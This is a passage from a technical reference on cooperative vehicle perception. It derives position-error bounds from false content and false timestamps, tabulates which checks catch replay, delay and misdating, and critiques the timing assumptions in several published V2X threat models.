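Identifier changes cause the opposite problem. A blacklisted insider is off the blacklist once it switches to its next identifier. An honest vehicle has to earn trust again after every change, and at ten messages per second its first five good messages take half a second, during which the car at the junction travels 7.5 m.

The checks also take time. GCP needs about 26 ms per frame, and STTrust added about 20 ms on one dataset, both on powerful graphics cards. A receiver has to include this delay in a report's age, or its estimate of the car's position will be off by another 30 to 40 cm.

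### Predicting old data forward

Latency compensation accepts old data and predicts what they would look like now, so it is not a check. SyncNet and CoBEVFlow work this way, as do two more recent systems, TraF-Align and the one by Han and colleagues. Researchers developed these methods to handle ordinary network delays. Tao and colleagues distinguish the system's inherent problems, including delay and synchronisation, from malicious participants, and Hu and colleagues make the same distinction.

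If the delay is honestly dated, compensation works even when an attacker causes it. For an object at constant speed v and a receiver with a correct clock,

predicted position − true position = v × (claimed age − age) = −v × timestamp error

The delay itself cancels out, and only the timestamp error remains, however quickly the report arrives.

Compensation can therefore increase the error. A receiver that treats the report as current makes an error of v × age, and compensation makes a larger one whenever the timestamp is wrong by more than the report's age. In the earlier example of a prompt report from a unit whose clock is 150 ms slow, compensation places the car 2.25 m too close to the junction, whereas without compensation the car would be 1.5 m too far away.

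Methods that estimate speed from a series of messages can make a second error. Suppose the unit captures two reports 100 ms apart, and they show the car 1.5 m apart, but the second timestamp is 50 ms late. The reports then appear to be 150 ms apart, which gives a speed of 10 m/s instead of 15. If the vehicle fuses the second report when it is 100 ms old, it calculates an age of 50 ms and moves the car forward by 0.5 m instead of 1.5 m. The wrong age accounts for 0.75 m of the error and the wrong speed for 0.25 m. If both timestamps were 50 ms late, the speed would be right and only the 0.75 m error would remain. An irregular clock error can therefore cause a larger position error than a constant one of the same size.

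Han and colleagues estimate the differences between clocks, which helps when clocks are wrong by accident. An attacker can still shift the estimate by delaying the exchange in one direction, and an insider can report false times.

A wrong correction also affects content checks. The 2.25 m error reduces the overlap between a 4 m car's predicted and true boxes to 0.28. If the receiver can see the car, the unit's correct measurement then looks false. It makes sense to check timing first, then align the data, and only then compare content. SafeCoop, which judged messages by their content without computing their age, detected delayed and replayed messages much less reliably than false ones.

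### What each check catches

The table assumes that the attacker does only what the column describes. "Forged content" means an outsider changes or invents a message. "Signed false content" comes from an insider. Replay and honestly dated delay involve genuine messages with correct timestamps. Misdating means an honest sender signs a wrong timestamp because its clock is wrong. "In view" means the check works only for objects that the receiver itself can see.

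| Check | Forged content | Signed false content | Replay | Honestly dated delay | Misdating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Comparison with own view | in view | in view | in view, if objects have moved | in view, if objects have moved | in view, if objects are moving |
| Agreement among senders | if enough honest senders see the area | if enough honest senders see the area | if enough current reports contradict it | if enough current reports contradict it | if the other senders' clocks are right |
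| Consistency over time | sudden or implausible motion | sudden or implausible motion | single old messages, but not a continuous recording | at most the start | at most sudden changes |
| Age window | no | no | recordings older than the limit | delays beyond the limit | errors that push the claimed age outside the window |
| Sequence number | no | no | yes, after first contact | no | no |
| Challenge and response, with a signature | yes | no | yes | delays beyond the limit | limits the true age but does not correct the timestamp |
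| Round-trip limit on clock synchronisation | no | no | no | no | limits the clock error at each device that uses it |
| Packet deadline | no | no | no | delays beyond the deadline, or only their start if there is no common clock | no, unless the error makes the transmission time look too long |
| Misalignment detection inside one vehicle | not designed for it | not designed for it | if the sensors then show different moments | if the sensors are late by different amounts | if it leads to wrong pairs |
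| Latency compensation | no | no | corrects the age but may count an object twice | corrects it, except for changes in motion | moves objects to the wrong place |

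## A threat model that covers both properties

### One bound for false content and false timing

An attacker who falsifies either the content or the timing of a report makes the receiver get a car's position wrong. A single bound on the position error can therefore cover both properties and show how much each contributes. The derivation below is original to this reference.

The threat model assumes that the receiver extrapolates each reported object's position at constant velocity. *Joint Age of Information and Self Risk Assessment* (2020) takes this rule from SAE J2945, a standard for vehicle radio. Sun, Huang and Cao (2026) apply the same rule in *CoMET* to objects that a roadside unit reports.

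The bound uses these quantities:

- e_s and e_v, the largest errors in the reported position and velocity at the capture time;
- A, the true age of the report at fusion, and A′, its claimed age;
- δ, the gap between the timestamp and the capture time;
- v, the object's speed at capture, and a, the most it can accelerate or brake.

The receiver calculates

estimated position = reported position + reported velocity × A′

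while the object is really at

true position = position at capture + velocity at capture × A + effect of acceleration

Subtracting one from the other leaves four errors. The reported position is wrong by at most e_s. The reported velocity is wrong by at most e_v, and the receiver applies it for a time A′. The receiver also predicts over the wrong length of time, which costs v × |A′ − A|. If its own clock is right, |A′ − A| equals δ. Finally, acceleration moves the object by at most ½·a·A² from where constant velocity would take it. Together,

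position error ≤ e_s + e_v·A′ + v·δ + ½·a·A²

If the receiver's clock is also wrong, δ must represent the full difference between the claimed and true age. The bound adds the four errors as if they were all in the same direction, so the actual error is usually smaller.

Message integrity protects the reported values, so an outsider cannot make e_s or e_v larger than the sender's own sensors and software make them. Temporal integrity limits δ and A.

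For the car approaching the junction, take e_s = 0.3 m, e_v = 0.5 m/s, v = 15 m/s and a = 3 m/s². The table gives each term in metres:

| Report | e_s | e_v·A′ | v·δ | ½·a·A² | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 100 ms old | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| 300 ms old and correctly dated | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.59 |
| 300 ms old but dated 200 ms too late, so it appears 100 ms old | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.135 | 3.49 |
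| 100 ms old, with the position altered by 3.1 m | 3.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.015 | 3.47 |

The last two reports do the same harm, but only the misdated one can come from an honest sender with every signature valid.

The value of 0.3 m for e_s is optimistic for real roads. Sun and colleagues used V2X-Seq, a set of recordings from real vehicles and roadside units, to compare where the two sides placed the same cars. The typical gap exceeded 1.5 m in about a fifth of the frames with at least three shared cars. Their method tracks and corrects this misalignment, leaving an error of about 0.4 m.

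The velocity term can also be much larger than 5 cm. Sun and colleagues calculate velocity from two successive messages, so an object that appears for the first time is assigned a velocity of zero. If that object is a car moving at 15 m/s, e_v is 15 m/s, and the bound for an honest report 100 ms old rises to 1.8 m. Formats that include each object's speed avoid this problem.

### Why age and misdating need separate limits

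In the table, an extra 200 ms of message age adds 22 cm of error if the receiver has the correct age and 3.1 m if it does not. Experiments by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. They placed the roadside unit's objects using the V2X-Seq dataset's own position corrections, then tested increasingly old messages. Average precision at an overlap of 0.7 fell only from 70.6 to 68.3 as the minimum age rose from 0 to 400 ms.

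In another simulation, the receiver looked up its own position at the wrong moment. The score was 85.1 with no lookup error and no delay. A known delay of 400 ms reduced it to 74.6, while a lookup error of 100 ms reduced it to 70.8. A lookup error adds a term to the bound equal to the receiver's own speed multiplied by the error. It shifts the apparent positions of parked cars as well as moving ones.

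*Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, reports a seemingly conflicting result on DAIR-V2X-C, another set of real recordings, where the benefit of cooperation falls sharply once messages take more than 100 ms. The two findings are compatible if the systems behind the survey's claim did not move old objects forward, because then all of a report's age counts as unknown. Differences between the datasets could also explain part of the gap.

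Information can reach a large age without an attacker. *Mode 0* (2026) models the age of vehicles' safety information on a busy radio channel where messages collide and get lost. At the critical load, the typical worst gap was about 385 ms with the paper's proposed scheduling and 841 ms with the existing method. With correct timestamps, the bounds for these ages are 0.71 m and 1.78 m, respectively. The acceleration term causes most of the increase because it grows with the square of the age.

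### From a tolerated error to a time limit

A designer can also start from the largest acceptable error, E, and work back to δ. The receiver knows A′ but not A, which can be as large as A′ + δ. The requirement is therefore

v·δ + ½·a·(A′ + δ)² ≤ E − e_s − e_v·A′

*Driver Assistance for Safe and Comfortable On-Ramp Merging* (2020) gives position limits for motorway driving of 1.40 m along the lane and 0.57 m across it. The next table uses the 1.40 m limit and 0.71 m, the shift at which a 4 m car fails the 0.7 overlap test. The claimed age is 100 ms, and the other values are unchanged.

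| Speed of the reported car | Largest δ for an error of 0.71 m | Largest δ for an error of 1.40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 64 ms | 185 ms |
| 54 km/h | 22 ms | 67 ms |
| 100 km/h | 12 ms | 37 ms |
| 130 km/h | 9 ms | 28 ms |

The merging paper also calls for the error along the lane to stay below 0.48 m 95% of the time. At 130 km/h, that leaves about 3 ms for δ, mainly because e_s accounts for 0.3 m.

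These limits cover the sender's and receiver's clocks together. If both reject time exchanges with round trips above 40 ms, their clocks can still disagree by 40 ms. That meets the 1.40 m limit at 54 km/h but narrowly misses it at 100 km/h. Undisturbed satellite time is far more accurate than any value in the table, so the limits matter mostly when a clock loses its satellite signal or someone interferes with it.

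The limit on age is much looser. With perfect timestamps, the error stays below 1.40 m until a report is about 700 ms old, at any speed, because the car's speed appears only in the misdating term. A single "maximum latency" in a specification therefore conflates two requirements that can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Who can change what

The table lists attackers by position. The "test" is a question a designer can ask about a system to find out whether it is exposed.

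| Attacker position | What it can change | Property broken | Assumption the attack relies on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the channel | A, by delaying or replaying genuine messages | temporal integrity, if the receiver misjudges the age | The receiver treats whatever arrives as current. | Does the receiver work out the right age for a late message, and reject one beyond the limit? |
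| Outsider on the channel, with a receiver that skips signature checks | any reported value, including the timestamp | message integrity, and temporal integrity if the timestamp changes | The receiver accepts unverified content. | Does the receiver reject a message after any change to it? |
| Outsider who overloads a roadside unit | A, for all messages through that unit | temporal integrity, if the delay goes unnoticed | Messages pass through the unit quickly. | Under full load, does the claimed age include the time spent in queues? |
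| Attacker on the sender's clock | δ, for everything the sender reports | temporal integrity | The sender trusts a single source of time. | Does the sender raise an alarm when two independent time sources disagree? |
| Attacker on the receiver's clock | A′, for every incoming message | temporal integrity | The receiver trusts a single source of time. | Does the receiver notice when all senders' messages seem to become older or newer at once? |
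| Insider that reports false content | e_s and e_v | neither, strictly speaking | A key holder reports what it measured. | Does anyone else with a view of the object agree? |
| Insider that misdates its own data | δ, by any amount | temporal integrity | A key holder writes down the time it reads. | Are shared objects displaced in proportion to their speed? |
| Insider that slows the receiver's software | A, for all data in the fused picture | neither, but availability suffers | Processing time stays short whatever the content. | Does fusion meet its deadline with the largest possible number of candidate objects? |
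| Attacker on the network inside one vehicle | the timing of the vehicle's own sensor data | temporal integrity, and message integrity if it edits timestamps in packets | Devices in the vehicle trust each other's time. | Do the camera and lidar still agree about moving objects? |

An attacker who can both delay messages and shift a clock can raise A and δ by the same amount so that A′ looks normal. The separate rows do not show this combined attack.

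The two clock rows do not require a broken protocol, since extra delay in one direction is enough to shift a clock. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites PTPsec, a countermeasure that looks for such delays by comparing paths that form a loop. But ordinary conditions can look like an attack. Han and colleagues note that delays between moving vehicles are generally unequal in the two directions and change over time.

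The row on slowing the receiver's software comes from the attack by Wang and colleagues. The last row, which concerns only sensors inside one vehicle, comes from the attacks by Shahriar and colleagues.

### The insider that misdates its own data

Suppose the roadside unit at the junction is malicious but has a valid key and a perfectly synchronised clock. It could read the correct time, add 200 ms and sign the result, and neither the signature nor secure synchronisation would prevent this. It could also store its reports and send each one five seconds later with a current timestamp. The misdating term would then be 75 m for the approaching car.

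This insider could lie about positions instead, but misdating a report has the advantage that everything in it really happened, so checking the content alone reveals little wrong. If someone does notice the error, it looks like the result of a faulty clock.

However, each kind of error shifts the reported objects in a different pattern. A timestamp error of 200 ms displaces a car at 15 m/s by 3 m, a cyclist at 5 m/s by 1 m and a parked car not at all. If the receiver has the wrong position for the roadside unit, all three shift by the same distance. If the sender lies about one object's position, only that object shifts. A receiver that can see several of the reported objects could therefore estimate which kind of error it faces.

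Such a test often has too few shared moving objects to compare. On V2X-Seq, Sun and colleagues found that 38% of messages contained no object that both sides had detected, and some of the shared objects in the rest were presumably parked. Their method also pairs detections only if they are within 2.5 m of each other, so it would treat a car displaced by 3 m as a different car. A test for timing errors would need to pair detections that are farther apart, which would produce more wrong pairs in dense traffic.

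A careful insider can avoid the pattern. The European message format has a separate measurement time for each object, so the unit could date the visible cars correctly and misdate only the hidden one. The receiver would then need another participant with a view behind the building to detect the false time, just as it would for a false position. The receiver also cannot tell from the test whether the sender lied or its clock failed. This does not affect the next braking decision, because the receiver has to correct or discard the report in either case.

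### What published threat models assume about time

In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks on robots and autonomous vehicles, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) classify timing and synchronisation attacks separately. They write that these attacks exploit "the implicit assumption that time is trustworthy". Several 2026 papers on collaborative perception make this assumption, though not all of them state it.

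In an appendix to their work on attacks that adapt to defences, Tao and colleagues assume that messages arrive within one frame, typically less than 100 ms, and that the receiver groups messages whose timestamps fall into the same frame window. Their attacker uses the same synchronisation as the other agents. For slower networks, they suggest that the attacker could compensate for the delay or wait for better conditions.

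The paper states that it groups messages into 100 ms windows, so a reader can calculate the position error this allows. For a car moving at 15 m/s, two honest messages in the same window can report positions up to 1.5 m apart. The grouping also depends on the timestamp, which an insider writes itself. An insider in this threat model could therefore choose which window its data falls into, although the paper does not consider this.

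*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats no vehicle's content as trusted, including the receiver's own sensor data. For each frame, its defence divides the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's features and compares the detected objects with those from the last frame that passed the check. The similarity between successive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

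In this model, malicious vehicles can falsify their features but not the time of capture. All the features in a frame have the same time index, and the paper does not explain what guarantees that this index is right. This omission matters because the check favors features that resemble the reference, which is an earlier frame. If a malicious vehicle resent its previous features with a new timestamp, they would probably resemble the reference at least as closely as fresh features would.

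Other papers address time even less. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, set aside channel security, authentication and message integrity as "orthogonal" to their defence against altered features. Their formulas number the rounds of communication but contain no capture times. Zhang, Zhang and Mao treat time as a constraint on the attacker, who must prepare false data in less than 50 ms. They also allow the attacker to send arbitrary fabricated messages, which would include false timestamps, but their attack changes only the features. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) lists replay among its four classes of attack, but defines it as capturing a legitimate message and sending it again at another time or place. This definition does not cover a sender that misdates its own data.

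Research on delay makes the opposite assumptions. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who floods a roadside unit with traffic but cannot alter legitimate messages or their timestamps. They also synchronise every clock to GPS. In the bound, A can therefore grow while δ stays near zero and the reported values are not falsified.

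Their software depends on synchronised clocks and honest senders more than the threat model implies. It corrects for a delay using the absolute difference between the two clock readings, so a message stamped 500 ms in the future would receive the same correction as one that is 500 ms old, when it should raise an alarm. Messages stamped in the future never arise if both assumptions hold.

Each of these threat models is reasonable for its own question, but combining two defences does not combine their guarantees. A content defence that assumes timestamps are correct and a delay defence that assumes senders are honest would both miss an insider that puts false timestamps on its data. A threat model should expose such gaps by stating who writes the timestamp, how far the clocks may disagree, how old a message may be and what the receiver does with older ones.

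### Is a second property worth its cost?

A sceptic could argue that protecting temporal integrity adds clocks, checks and false alarms to address a minor risk. In the driving tests by Gao and colleagues, delayed and replayed messages did less harm than false content. Similarly, in the results of Sun and colleagues on V2X-Seq, known delay reduced accuracy far less than position errors did. On this view, designers should work on content and calibration first.

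The evidence supports the argument when messages are old, but not when they are misdated. Sun and colleagues' receiver knew when each message was captured. Gao and colleagues did not match their attacks in strength. Under the bound, for a car at 15 m/s, an extra 100 ms of age adds about 10 cm to the error if the receiver knows the age, whereas misdating the message by 100 ms adds 1.5 m.

Delay can also be dangerous when the receiver does not account for it. Gupta and colleagues had a real car follow a simulated one along a 230 m test lane, using real radio equipment. They measured delays of 100 to 2,000 ms under attack and reproduced such delays in 13 scenarios, testing each with two vehicles and with three. When the leading car shared only its current state, seven trials with two vehicles and seven with three ended in a collision, mostly at delays above about one second. There were no collisions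 when it shared its planned path for the next 16 seconds.

However, that result is not clear evidence that timestamps help, because the follower avoided every collision with the shared plan alone, whether or not it used timestamps to align the plan with the present. Using them made the car more cautious. Compared with attack-free driving, its control effort, a measure of how hard it accelerated and braked, rose by up to 109% with timestamps and up to 76% without. These were car-following tests in a single lane, where a plan stays useful for longer than at a junction.

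The direct overhead is small. Gupta and colleagues' messages, including the planned path and timestamps, were 272 bytes each, or about 44 kilobits per second at 20 messages per second. European perception messages already contain signed measurement times, so an age check adds only a subtraction and a comparison. The main burden is keeping clocks accurate to within a few tens of milliseconds when someone may be interfering with them, which requires a second source of time but no exceptional hardware.

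Strict age limits throw away useful data. On the busy channel in *Mode 0*, a vehicle with a limit of 300 ms would sometimes drop a car that it could still locate to within 0.71 m. A sensible design would therefore be strict about δ and more lenient about A, and would pass the growing uncertainty to the planner instead of deleting the object at a fixed age.

The objection is stronger when the attacker is an insider. An insider who can sign a false time can also sign a false position, and a secure clock prevents neither. Comparing reports with other participants' observations can expose both, so a system that already does this gains little protection from a separate defence against deliberate misdating. It still benefits from distinguishing clock faults from lies, so that it can correct an honest roadside unit with a bad clock and exclude one that is lying.
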